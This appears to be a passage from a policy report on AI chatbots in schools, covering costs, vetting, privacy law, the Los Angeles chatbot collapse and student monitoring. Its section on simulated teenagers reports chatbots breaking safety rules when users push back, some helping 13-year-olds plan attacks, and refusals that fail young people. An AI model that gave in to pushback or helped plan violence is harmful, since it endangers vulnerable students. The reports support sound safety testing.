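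The design of the screen may be an obstacle for students with disabilities. A special education teacher in Taiwan said that some tools have small text that can't be enlarged, take too many steps to use, and offer few color choices. Some of her students can't get started at all. Vendors could fix these problems cheaply, but schools can't fix them themselves. Another Taiwanese teacher, whose students have conditions including autism and dyslexia, taught them to ask ChatGPT how much they could study for an exam in an hour a day. She thought they would use this planning skill for life.

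### Chatbots for weak connections

A school with a poor internet connection can use a chatbot that runs over a phone network, share a few devices, or run a model on its own computer. The costs below are for one session of fifteen exchanges and exclude hardware. They assume electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour and text messages at 2 cents each, though message prices vary widely by country.

| Set-up | Hardware | Cost per session | Answer quality | Who can read the chat |
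|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages | any mobile phone | about $1.55 | strong model, but replies must be short | chatbot operator, phone company |
| WhatsApp | smartphone with a data plan | about 5 cents, plus a little data | strong model | chatbot operator |
| Shared school laptops | one laptop for several students, and internet | about 5 cents | strong model | vendor and, with a school account, the school |
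| Small model on a laptop | laptop with 8 GB of memory, no internet | under 1 cent | more mistakes, especially outside English | nobody, unless the school keeps records |
| Larger model on a powerful computer | graphics card costing up to $2,500, no internet | under 1 cent | close to the best models of a year before | nobody, unless the school keeps records |

Text messages work on the simplest phones but are expensive. A reply of 150 tokens is about 650 characters, which phone networks split into five messages. At 2 cents a message, fifteen replies cost $1.50, about thirty times as much as the model. Replies in Arabic, Hindi or Amharic cost about twice as much, because a message holds fewer than half as many characters in those scripts. A chatbot that keeps every reply to one message costs far less but has little room to show the steps of a math problem. Students may also have to pay for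 the messages they send.

Using a chatbot on WhatsApp requires a smartphone, but an entire written session uses less data than loading a typical web page. Rori, a math tutor that raised test scores in a trial in Ghana, runs on WhatsApp. Schools that rely on WhatsApp depend on its owner, Meta. In January 2026 Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's service for businesses, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the app. Competition authorities in several countries challenged the rule.

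Schools lose most of the oversight that a school account provides when students use chatbots over these phone networks. The company running the chatbot can still screen conversations for signs of danger, but it usually has only a phone number, which may belong to a parent or be shared by a family. It can't easily tell how old the user is or which school to call. Teachers can't open a transcript, and administrators can't search old conversations. Text messages are not encrypted, and they stay on the phone. Parents may find that record useful, but a student who wants to ask about violence at home can't safely do so on a phone her father also uses.

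Students who share devices can still use the strong model under the school's controls. A laptop that costs $128 a year costs $32 per student when four students share it. In a World Bank pilot in Nigeria that reported learning gains, pairs of students worked at school computers with a teacher in the room. But when two students share an account, an alert about a message doesn't show which of them wrote it, and students who forget to sign out leave their conversations open to the next class. Phones are easier to keep charged than laptops. A phone battery stores about 15 watt-hours and a laptop battery about 50, so a solar panel that charges ten phones a day can charge only three laptops.

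An open-weight model, which anyone can download, works without internet once it is on a computer. A small one with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) takes up about 2 gigabytes when compressed. It will run on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory but will struggle on the cheapest Chromebooks, which have 4. The computer has to read the whole model from memory for each token it writes. An ordinary laptop can read about 40 gigabytes per second, which limits it to 20 tokens per second, and in practice it may reach only 10. A 150-token reply then takes 15 seconds, so a class of thirty sharing one laptop would wait seven or eight minutes for everyone to get one answer. The electricity costs about $11 a year if the laptop draws 50 watts for six hours every school day.

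A more powerful computer fixes the speed problem and much of the quality problem. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that one top gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could run open models about as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Spread over four years and 300 students, the card costs about $2 per student a year. But it can draw over 500 watts, which is a lot for a school that runs on solar panels or a generator. Someone also has to install the software and fix it when it fails.

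When a model runs on the school's own computer, no student data leaves the building and the school has no vendor contract to negotiate. But no company's software monitors the conversations, so if a student writes that she wants to hurt herself, no teacher gets an alert. The school also loses the age settings that Google applies to Gemini and the separate program that checks Khanmigo's math. The model will still refuse some harmful requests because its developer trained it to, but students who can access the software may be able to replace the model with a version that doesn't. The school can save conversations on the same computer for a teacher to read, if it has someone to set this up and a teacher with the time.

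## Checking a chatbot before students use it

Most schools use chatbots that run on a vendor's computers, so they have to trust that company with whatever students type. Vetting means checking a tool's privacy, security, safety and educational value before a school allows it. Sequeira reports in *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (2026) that districts usually require the vendor to sign a data agreement, fill in a security questionnaire and pass legal, privacy and security reviews. A vendor could meet all these requirements even if its chatbot teaches poorly or responds badly to a frightened twelve-year-old, so a careful district also tests the chatbot itself.

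| Step | Who can do it | Skill it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Define the need | curriculum director, teachers | knowing where students struggle |
| Test with adults | a few teachers and technical staff | subject knowledge |
| Review privacy law | privacy officer or lawyer | federal and state student privacy law |
| Sign a data privacy agreement | lawyer, then superintendent | contract negotiation |
| Review security | cybersecurity staff | reading technical audits |
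| Test safety and accuracy for the age group | teachers, counselors | knowing how students of that age write, and the signs of a crisis |
| Run a pilot | volunteer teachers and their classes | close supervision, comparing results |
| Decide | superintendent, school board | weighing the findings against cost |
| Repeat when the model changes | the people who ran the earlier tests | keeping good records |

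### Defining the need and testing with adults

The Sumner County schools in Tennessee started with a specific problem, middle school reading scores that had stopped rising. Superintendent Scott Langford wanted to know whether AI could give students immediate feedback and show teachers during the lesson where students were stuck. With a goal that specific, a district knows what to look for in a trial.

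Sometimes the district already owns a suitable tool. Instructure, which makes the Canvas learning platform, found that districts had access to 3,001 digital tools on average, while students and educators used about four. The count comes from what people opened through Canvas, so actual use is probably higher, but few districts are likely to be tracking thousands of products.

Leslie Eaves of the Southern Regional Education Board, which advises schools in 16 states, told Sequeira that adults should try an AI tool before students do. If the adults use invented names and details, they expose no student data, and a lawyer may not have to review a product that teachers would have rejected anyway. They can also question the vendor, and Stephen Aguilar of the University of Southern California, who used to develop education software, suggests treating a company's failure to answer in plain English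 as a warning, according to The Markup's *California’s Two Biggest School Districts Botched AI deals*.

### Privacy law

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, covers schools and colleges that receive money from the US Department of Education. It gives parents the right to see their child's education records and generally bars schools from sharing identifiable information in those records without written consent. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or enter college.

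Schools rarely ask parents to sign a form for each piece of software. They rely instead on a FERPA exception for "school officials," which can include a vendor that does work the school's own staff would otherwise do. The school must directly control how the vendor uses the records, and the vendor may use them only for the agreed purpose. A teacher who pastes a class list with grades into a personal chatbot account probably fails this test, because the school has no control over what the company does with the records. Parents can't sue under FERPA, which makes a good contract with the vendor more important.

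The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies whose online services are aimed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting such children's data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, requires these companies to notify parents and get verifiable consent, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The FTC's 2025 amendments to its rule took full effect on April 22, 2026 (Dupree and Bates, 2026, *COPPA’s Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*). Companies now have to give fuller notices and meet specific requirements on data retention and security (Braswell, *Enforcement Begins Soon for Significant COPPA Rule Amendments*).

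The FTC left out the change that matters most to schools. Its guidance has long allowed schools to consent to educational technology on parents' behalf. The FTC had proposed writing this into the rule but dropped the idea to avoid conflict with expected changes to the Department of Education's FERPA regulations, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2025* (2025). The FTC said it would keep enforcing the law according to its existing guidance.

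PIPC, a student privacy group, called the omission a serious disappointment. It cited a warning from AASA, the superintendents' association, that a ban on school consent would burden schools and might lead teachers to give up on educational software. Supporters of such a ban want each parent to be able to refuse. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, it is generally agreed that COPPA's application to software in schools is ambiguous. A district can still consent for its younger students, but it relies on guidance that the FTC can revise more easily than a rule. High schools can mostly ignore the question because their students are over 13, so the hardest legal work falls on elementary schools.

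Most states have student privacy laws, which are often more specific than federal law. Illinois, for example, requires districts to have a written agreement with each vendor that collects student data and to publish a list of these vendors. Somebody in each district has to know the state's requirements, because a national vendor's standard contract may not meet them.

### The contract and the security review

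A data privacy agreement limits what the vendor may do with student data. It should specify who owns the data, which other companies receive it, when the vendor deletes it, and how quickly the vendor must report a breach. Pennsylvania's education department advises schools to find out who controls the data entered into any AI tool and to limit collection to what is necessary. New York City prohibits vendors from training AI models on student data and requires them to disclose what their AI tools can do.

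If a lawyer finds a weak clause, a large district can ask for a change, but a district that has to buy on standard terms, as Khan Academy's small customers do, can only accept the clause or not buy the chatbot.

The security reviewer checks whether the vendor encrypts the data, which of its employees can open student conversations, and how it protects their accounts. The vendor often sends each conversation to another company that runs the model, and the reviewer then has to check both companies. An independent audit is better evidence than a questionnaire the vendor fills out itself, but it takes training to notice what the auditors didn't examine.

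### Testing for the age group

Teachers and counselors then test the chatbot with messages like those their students would write, including some that are misspelled, some in a second language and some that hint at self-harm. They also need to know the right answers, because a mistake in a fluent explanation is easy to miss.

A short test will probably miss rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful or badly wrong reply in one conversation out of 200. A teacher who tries 20 conversations has about a 90 percent chance (0.995 to the 20th power) of seeing nothing wrong. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, the teacher would need about 600 conversations, which would take 30 hours at three minutes each. If 800 students then have 50 conversations each in a year, the failure will occur about 200 times. Testers can improve these odds by concentrating on the topics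 where failure is most likely or would do the most harm.

A district with 80,000 students would need the same 30 hours, so this is another fixed cost. Districts with few staff will probably run only the 20 conversations.

### Pilots and decisions

Sumner County began with a five-day trial of Coursemojo, an AI tool for literacy lessons, in one sixth-grade classroom. It then extended the pilot to half of its sixth-grade classrooms and has kept using the tool since. A five-day trial can show whether students can log in and understand the feedback, but it is too short to show a change in reading scores. Running the longer pilot in half the classrooms leaves the other half for comparison, though the comparison is fair only if both groups started with similar students and teachers.

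Pilots can also expose problems that adults overlooked. Janice Mak of Arizona State University told Sequeira about a middle school pilot in which an AI tool misread or unfairly penalized students who were still learning English. The students noticed, and their teacher turned the problem into a lesson on bias. If the tool had been grading real work, some of those students would have received lower marks than they deserved.

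The people who make the final decision may never have used the product, and they need to know what they are approving. In San Diego, school board members did not know that the district had bought a tool that suggested grades for students' writing. The tool was part of a larger contract with the publisher Houghton Mifflin. The board passed that contract unanimously and without discussion, along with more than 70 other items, according to The Markup. A teacher who liked the tool because it saved her time said it sometimes gave the wrong grade.

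### Starting again when the product changes

Vendors update their models, and a new version can behave differently from the one that passed. Aguilar therefore thinks evaluation has to be continuous. Repeat checks take less staff time if staff save the test messages and replies, because they can then send the same messages to the new version and read only the answers that have changed.

Sometimes the change comes in a product that schools didn't consider a chatbot, such as a search engine. In September 2026 the Los Angeles school district blocked generative AI on the roughly 378,000 devices it gives to students while a committee drafts a policy, Dale reports in *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (2026). In November Google announced that schools could use its search engine only if they opted in to AI, and the district said it was reviewing the announcement, Yu reports in *How will LAUSD respond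 to Google's AI mandate?* (2026). The district therefore had to reconsider a search engine its students used every day.

### Allentown and districts without a lawyer

The Allentown School District in Pennsylvania has roughly 16,000 students, most from low-income families. It reviews AI programs in two phases and will not negotiate on some student safety and data security requirements. The vendor must agree that chat logs and everything else users create belong exclusively to the district. The vendor must also state explicitly that it will not sell student data or use it to train AI models.

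The ownership clause matters most when something goes wrong. If a vendor goes bankrupt, for example, a district that owns the chat logs has stronger grounds to demand them back before somebody else buys the vendor's assets. Superintendent Carol Birks told Sequeira that Allentown has "built strong internal capacity" for these decisions, but that the whole burden falls on individual districts and state guidance would help.

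A district with two technicians and no lawyer can do some of this work as well as Allentown can, because its teachers know what their students need and can try out a chatbot themselves. The legal and security reviews are harder to replace. The simplest option is to let only staff use chatbots and forbid them to enter student information. This removes most of the privacy questions, but students get no direct benefit. A small district can also accept only products whose standard terms already ban both selling student data and training on it, or join a privacy agreement that a vendor has signed with other districts.

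A district can reuse a larger neighbor's findings for some checks but not others. A vendor's security is usually about the same for every district that buys the same service, so a second review would add little. But the neighbor's findings may not show whether the chatbot suits the district's own students. In *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (2026), Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino report that Rachel White, who studies superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, warns districts against relying on a trusted colleague's recommendation without doing their own checks.

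Even a district that follows all this advice may fall behind. Alix Gallagher, who works on education policy at Stanford, told The Markup that keeping up with AI in school products is "close to impossible" for districts, especially small ones with no staff to spare. She thinks trusted nonprofits or state officials should help decide which tools are safe.

### Who has the staff to do this

The best recent figures on technical staff come from CoSN, the association of school technology leaders. It emailed a 45-question survey to district technology leaders between January and March 2026 and counted one response from each of 607 districts in 44 states. The survey's stated margin of error is 4 percent, but leaders chose whether to answer, so the real uncertainty is larger. Lightspeed Systems, which sells filtering and monitoring software to schools, was one of the partners that helped with the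 survey.

Small districts are underrepresented in the sample. About a third of the responses came from districts with fewer than 1,750 students, but about half of all American districts have fewer than 1,000. A district with no technology leader had nobody to answer the questions. CoSN doesn't report results for rural districts separately, and it received no responses from Mississippi, West Virginia or New Mexico, three of the country's poorest states. The shortages in the smallest and poorest districts may therefore be worse than the survey suggests.

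Two-thirds of the districts said they had enough people for basic technical support, such as installing software and running the network. However, 65 percent were short of cybersecurity staff, and the same share had no dedicated cybersecurity budget. Fifty-eight percent were short of people to support the technology used in teaching. Vetting a chatbot requires these scarcer skills. A technician who keeps the Wi-Fi running may not know how to judge a vendor's security audit or whether a chatbot tutor gives away too many answers.

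Among districts with fewer than 1,750 students, 78 percent have one to three technical staff. Districts of Allentown's size most often have 11 to 20, and most districts with more than 25,000 students have over 50. A district with two technicians for 1,000 students has more per student than one with 60 for 50,000, but the two have to do everything, while a staff of 60 can include somebody who works only on security.

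Most districts have some process for free tools. CoSN found that 65 percent require a review by technical staff and 61 percent keep a list of approved apps, while 14 percent have no process. Having a process doesn't guarantee that people use it. One technology leader complained that supervisors and directors still buy products without researching them.

Districts also ask vendors for less information than they could. Only 55 percent require information about a product's safety, 41 percent about the evidence behind its design, and 29 percent about whether students with disabilities can use it. Nearly a third require none of the kinds of information CoSN asked about. Technology leaders also find evidence the hardest of these to judge, with 28 percent rating it difficult. Vendors have less reason to pay for a study if they never have to show evidence of learning.

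### The federal help that disappeared

Small districts used to get some of this expertise free from the federal government. The Department of Education's Office of Educational Technology was the only federal office that gave schools policy guidance on cybersecurity, and the government eliminated it in March 2025. In September 2025 the government stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which had given districts of any size free security services and real-time warnings of attacks. MS-ISAC then began charging for membership, though districts in some states, including California, have since regained free service.

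In *Cybersecurity Governance in California K-12 School Districts*, Lee (2026) surveyed 43 technology leaders in the state in spring 2026 about the effects of the cuts. Among the 27 districts that had actively used MS-ISAC, leaders felt significantly less secure after the cuts, and two-thirds said that threats they had previously managed had become more urgent. The study measured how secure leaders felt, so it can't show whether attackers succeeded more often.

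Money was also tighter for the districts that used MS-ISAC. Of these, 70 percent (about 19 of 27) reported a change in their cybersecurity funding, compared with 38 percent (about 6 of 16) of the other districts. With so few districts, a few different answers would shrink the gap considerably. Some MS-ISAC users may also have been losing money for other reasons, such as the end of pandemic aid.

Lee also sorted the districts by their finances and their organization, such as staffing and a plan for responding to attacks. Thirteen were weak on both. Another 16 had fairly stable finances but had not made basic preparations, which Lee attributes to the lack of any outside requirement. Twelve were strong on both, but interviews suggested they had usually improved only after a crisis of their own. Restoring federal money would help the first group most, while the second may need a rule or a deadline.

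### The collapse of the Los Angeles chatbot

Los Angeles Unified, the country's second-largest school district, has lawyers, purchasing officials and its own inspector general. In 2023 its board approved a $6.2 million contract with AllHere, a small Boston company, to build a chatbot called Ed for students and their families. AllHere had started by texting students about attendance and had little or no experience with AI, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026).

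Superintendent Alberto Carvalho introduced the chatbot Ed on March 20, 2024, and said it would be available immediately to 55,000 students in 101 schools. Officials later described a much smaller test with samples of students and parents at a few schools. Within about three months, AllHere had furloughed most of its staff, its chief executive had left, and the district had taken the chatbot offline. A former AllHere manager told the news site The 74 that the company had not properly protected students' private data in the rush to launch.

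The district had paid AllHere about $3 million. Education Week (2026) reported that the district said the money was for services the company had provided, but Keierleber and Moore found this hard to confirm because the district was slow to release the records. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024.

Two months later federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she inflated the company's finances to obtain millions of dollars from investors, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024). She pleaded not guilty. The court postponed conferences in her case three times in 2025 so the two sides could discuss a resolution. As of March 2026, the file showed no activity since the last postponement in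 September 2025.

On February 25, 2026, the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, as well as the Florida home of Debra Kerr, a consultant and longtime associate of his who had worked to win the contract for AllHere. Kerr says AllHere owes her a $630,000 commission. The board placed Carvalho on paid leave two days later, and he resigned on June 21, as Blume reports in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* (2026). He denies any wrongdoing and says he had no part in choosing AllHere. When he resigned, prosecutors had charged neither him nor Kerr, and the investigation was still open.

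If the charges are true, AllHere deceived investors, who normally examine a company's accounts more closely than a school district would. Better vetting might not have uncovered any fraud, but it could have raised questions about the company's lack of AI experience, and a smaller start would have cost less. Sumner tried a finished product in one classroom before expanding. Los Angeles ordered a custom chatbot, Ed, so its teachers had nothing to test before the district signed, and no other district had used it.

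A very small district would be unlikely to make this mistake, because no company would build it a custom chatbot. Large districts can commission such projects, and a superintendent's public enthusiasm may make it harder for their experts to object. In 2013 Los Angeles announced a plan to give iPads to all of its roughly 650,000 students. That plan also faltered, amid an FBI investigation that ended without charges. The district could absorb its loss on Ed, which was less than $6 per student.

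In July 2024 Carvalho said a task force of outside experts would examine what had gone wrong, and he expected it to finish in about three months. By March 2026 the district had released no findings. Other districts still can't tell which checks Los Angeles made before it chose AllHere.

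## Supervising students' conversations

Even a chatbot that passes every check will sometimes fail, and somebody has to notice in time to help. Several safeguards operate while a student is typing, each with access to different information.

| Safeguard | What it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | the current conversation, and sometimes notes from earlier ones | who the student is, and what she does after closing the laptop |
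| The vendor's filter | each message and reply | slang and hints that its designers didn't anticipate |
| Age settings | the age on the account | a student who gave a false age |
| The teacher's dashboard | full transcripts from the school's chatbot | conversations the teacher has no time to open |
| School monitoring software | school email and documents, and in some districts everything typed on a school laptop | personal phones, and often the chatbot's replies |
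| A person who reads alerts | the flagged passage, plus anything that person knows about the student | whatever the software did not flag |

Chatbots are trained to refuse some requests and to suggest help when a user mentions suicide. These responses are available at any hour and cost the school nothing extra, but a general chatbot doesn't phone a parent. The vendor's filter is a separate program that can block a message or send an alert. Age settings determine which rules apply, and they are more reliable on school accounts, where the district sets the age group, than on personal accounts, where a teenager can enter any birth date.

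Monitoring software comes from other companies and covers much more than chatbots. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) identified 14 companies that sell it to schools and analyzed their websites. Twelve monitor students around the clock, including outside school, and ten use AI to flag what students write. Only six have people who check the flags, and only two respond to a crisis with their own staff, who may call the police. These are the companies' own descriptions, so actual practice may differ.

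### Tests with simulated teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch and half after. Child psychiatrists chose 201 mental health prompts that called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service. ChatGPT offered such a resource in 77 percent of these cases before the launch and 74 percent after.

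ChatGPT named a hotline in 33 percent of the cases before the launch of its teen settings and 23 percent after. The rate fell from 88 to 77 percent on suicide and self-harm prompts, and from 63 to 3 percent on depression prompts. However, the share of replies that urged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent, and clinicians judged much of the advice sound. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the drop.

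The alerts to parents did worse. Testers wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, for up to an hour at a time, and no alert arrived. OpenAI told Common Sense Media that alerts start working only about three hours after a parent and teenager link their accounts, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Accounts with weeks of such conversations produced four alerts in total, and one came three days after the first serious message.

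Testers also registered accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as middle school homework and locker combinations. OpenAI says it estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, but none of these accounts switched to the teen version, even after testers gave their age as 13.

A teenager may also argue with the chatbot or take something back. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study from Stanford and the testing company Vals AI, simulated 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and users aged 13 to 17, varying how the teenager responded within the same scenario. When the teenager pushed back, the rate at which chatbots broke safety rules on diagnosis, medication and drug misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and more than 80 percent of the chatbots showed an increase. The chatbots tested had no standing instructions about teenage users, which a school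 product would normally have.

In one of the ChatGPT tests, a tester described going three days without sleep and hearing voices, then wrote that it was a joke. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory but also suggested talking to an adult. A district testing a chatbot should therefore dispute its replies as well as send it single messages.

Chatbots also differ in how safely they respond to simulated suicidal crises, which *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 warning signs of harm per trial, against 5.0 for general chatbots. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were clearly the safest, Grok 4.3 was about as harmful as the companion apps, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was in between. Many districts give students Gemini, which may respond more safely in school accounts for under-18s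 because Google applies stricter rules to them.

In early 2026, the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots on violence. They opened accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and ran 18 scenarios that included school shootings and bombings. *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that eight of the ten helped to plan attacks, and that Perplexity and Meta AI did so in almost all their responses.

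Refusing to answer can also be the wrong response. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), researchers showed chatbots' replies to 19 social workers, therapists and psychologists who work with vulnerable young people. They conclude that safety tests often count a refusal as appropriate without checking with such professionals, and so can miss replies that would harm a young person. A student who mentions abuse at home and gets only a refusal may not go on to tell an adult.

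These tests mainly cover general chatbots and companion apps, and a tutor made for schools might do better because it handles fewer subjects. Common Sense Media's review *Khanmigo* credits Khan Academy with limiting conversations to activities it is more confident will work as intended. The review also warns that students may not check Khanmigo's answers, because they already trust the Khan Academy lessons around it.

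### From a message to a counselor

Suppose a ninth-grader is working on a history assignment in Khanmigo at 9:40 p.m. and types, "i dont think anyone would miss me." Within seconds, the chatbot should ask whether she is safe, urge her to tell an adult, and direct her to the 988 crisis line, which Americans can call or text at any hour.

Khanmigo's filter also has to flag the sentence, which a simple keyword list would miss because it contains no word such as "suicide". If the filter works, the teacher who set the assignment gets an alert, but she has probably stopped reading school email for the night. If she opens it at 7:30 the next morning, nearly ten hours will have passed since the student sent the message. If the student sent it on a Friday night and she opened the alert on Monday morning, the delay would be almost 58 hours.

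After reading the transcript, the teacher goes to the school counselor, who calls the girl out of class, asks her directly about suicide, phones her parents and arranges care. In a school without its own counselor, the teacher can turn only to the principal, who may not be trained to judge the risk, or to a counselor who covers several schools and may not be there for days.

Monitoring software with human reviewers can shorten the wait at night. In Arizona's Marana district, Gaggle, a well-known monitoring company, uses AI to flag worrying text, and its staff review each flag before informing the school, according to Arizona Agenda. A reviewer might call the district ten minutes after the girl typed her message. But someone at the district still has to answer the phone, and that person needs the family's number and the authority to send help if the family doesn't answer.

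If the girl had used ChatGPT on her own phone, the school would have learned nothing. Her parents might have received an alert if they had linked their accounts to hers, but the tests described above suggest that they could not have relied on getting one.

Even schools that have counselors have few of them. American public schools had one for every 371 students in 2024–25, slightly better than the year before, according to the American School Counselor Association, which recommends one for every 250. In the 35 states that provide separate figures by school level, high schools met that target, with 195 to 224 students per counselor, while elementary and middle schools had 571 to 694, according to K-12 Dive. Totals in the association's *Student-to-School-Counselor Ratio 2024–2025* work out to 172 students per counselor in Vermont and 397 in Texas.

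The association calculates these figures from state totals, so they don't show how counselors are divided between rich and poor schools. Any difference would matter, because research summarized in a Minnesota House of Representatives document links the recommended ratio in high-poverty schools to better attendance, fewer disciplinary incidents and higher graduation rates.

A district with 800 students would have about two counselors at the national rate. If one is out sick and the other is at the elementary school, nobody is free to talk to the ninth-grader. Counselors also have other work to do. In a survey by the American School Counselor Association (2025), 54 percent called high caseloads a significant challenge, and 59 percent said the same of being given duties that should not be theirs.

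### The hours that alerts take

A district can estimate its workload from the number of alerts per student, the share that are false and the time each one takes:

hours per year = students × alerts per student × (false share × minutes per false alert + genuine share × minutes per genuine alert) ÷ 60

Lawrence, Kansas, a district with about 10,000 students, provides real figures for the first two. The Associated Press analyzed Gaggle records from Lawrence in 2025 and counted more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, or about 0.12 per student. School officials had judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. The table applies these rates to a small and a large district. It assumes that staff spend 10 minutes dismissing a false alert and 90 minutes handling a genuine one, including talking to the student, calling the family and writing up what happened.

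| | 800 students | 80,000 students |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per year | 96 | 9,600 |
| Hours on false alerts | 11 | 1,067 |
| Hours on genuine alerts | 48 | 4,800 |
| Total staff hours | 59 | 5,867 |
| Staff time per student | 4.4 minutes | 4.4 minutes |
| Hours per year outside the school day | 7,320 | 7,320 |

The large district would need about four full-time people to read alerts, and the small one about 4 percent of one counselor's year. That work grows with the number of students, so neither district has an advantage, but being available at night costs the small district more per student. Nights, weekends and vacations add up to 7,320 hours a year in both districts. If each paid one employee $3 an hour to stay near a phone, it would spend about $22,000 a year, or $27 per student in the small district and 27 cents in the large one.

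The estimate depends on how staff handle false alerts. If they interview the student and call the parents each time, a false alert might take 45 minutes, and the small district's total would rise from 59 hours to 96. The estimate also uses Lawrence's rates, which come from scans of school accounts, and a chatbot could produce alerts more or less often.

Human reviewers at the monitoring company make a larger difference. If a product without them sent the small district ten times as many alerts, including the same 32 genuine ones, staff would spend 155 hours on false alerts instead of 11. Lawrence had a similar problem with its previous system, which matched keywords and could not distinguish threats from school essays. That system produced 546,572 detections for review in the period after Gaggle launched there, and a district official said a large majority were false, according to the Lawrence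 Journal-World. At ten seconds each, checking them would take about 1,500 hours.

In Lawrence, Gaggle at first sent staff so many alerts that a district leader apologized to them. Students writing about their struggles in college application essays set off some of the non-urgent alerts. People who open two false alerts for every genuine one may start to skim, and they could easily miss a message like the one in the earlier example.

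### The lawsuits over Gaggle

Before school one October morning, a sophomore in Marana asked his mother how to handle a bad grade in English. He began drafting an email to his teacher on his school Chromebook. As a joke, he typed a threat to shoot up the school unless he got a better grade, read it aloud to her and deleted it. The principal called within an hour, according to *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron*, Joshua Dunn's opinion article in Education Next. The school suspended him for 10 days and later extended the suspension to 45, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports, citing the family's court filing.

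His parents are suing the district in federal court, alleging that it violated his rights to free speech and due process. EFF, a digital rights group, has filed a brief arguing that using a school laptop or email account does not automatically put a student "on campus." That matters because in 2021 the Supreme Court sharply limited schools' power to punish off-campus speech. If the court hearing the parents' case accepts EFF's argument, schools could have less power to punish students for what they type to a school chatbot at home, though they could still use an alert to offer help.

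Nine current and former students sued the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, in August 2025, arguing that Gaggle's scans were illegal searches and interfered with their work as student journalists. Administrators had agreed to exempt the journalists from monitoring, but the students say the district never did, according to Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*. Dunn writes that two Lawrence students were accused of uploading child pornography because of photographs of fully clothed people, taken for a class assignment. The district denies that the monitoring violated students' rights, and a jury trial is scheduled for January 2027.

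The Lawrence school district's contract with Gaggle cost $162,000, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*. The contract ran from 2023 to the summer of 2025. If it covered two school years, the price was about $8 per student a year, close to what Khanmigo costs. The district then moved to a similar product, ManagedMethods, without a school board vote. When student journalists asked for records about the change, the district responded slowly and tried to charge them almost $13,000. A federal judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay the students' legal costs of $113,480, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). Those costs, which cover only the dispute over records, equal 70 percent of what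 the district paid for Gaggle.

### The case for and against monitoring

Monitoring can reveal a danger no adult would otherwise know about. Students often write at night, and some type things they would never say to a teacher. The family suing Google over Gemini complains that no alert went out, and a school that monitors nothing may face the same complaint. Lawrence officials argued that Gaggle was more accurate than their old system and alerted staff much sooner when a child needed help.

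Researchers have produced little evidence that monitoring prevents harm. O'Daffer and Bloss point to a shortage of studies on whether it works, and The Emancipator (2026) reports the same from another researcher. The lack of evidence doesn't show that monitoring is useless, because a prevented suicide leaves no record to count. But a district that buys it is relying mostly on the vendor's claims.

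The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, argues that monitoring diverts money from counselors and other staff with a proven effect on safety, according to The Emancipator. In Lawrence, $81,000 a year would have paid for roughly one more counselor. At the national rate, a district of that size has about 27 counselors, so one more would have helped some students a good deal but would not have been on duty at night. The argument is stronger where a district buys monitoring but has no counselor to act on the alerts.

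Students also change what they write when they are monitored. In research by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58 percent said they don't share their true thoughts or ideas online because of monitoring, according to a hearing record of the U.S. Congress (2025). Monitoring could make a school chatbot safer but less useful, because a student who hides her confusion in math gets worse help. A student who wants to ask about abuse at home may not ask at all.

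The burden of monitoring falls more heavily on poorer students. Students whose only computer comes from the school do all their typing where the district can read it, as O'Daffer and Bloss note, while classmates with their own laptops can keep some of their lives private. Hurkadli and Stewart (2026) argue in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that surveillance exposes students of color, immigrants, LGBTQ+ students and students with disabilities to more discipline and more contact with the police. A false alert can do a lot of damage if it goes to a police officer rather than ending in a conversation with a counselor, which does little.

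Few districts can check whether their software flags some groups unfairly. Burch, Byon and colleagues (2026), in *How Districts Can Align AI with Students' Civil Rights*, surveyed leaders in 27 large urban districts and found that only about half had any procedure for assessing bias. They also found that districts serving mostly students of color spend more per student on AI, and that the districts most exposed to these tools often have the fewest staff to evaluate them. A simple annual check would compare each group's share of alerts and punishments with its share of enrollment, by race, income, disability and language.

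### What happens when schools block chatbots

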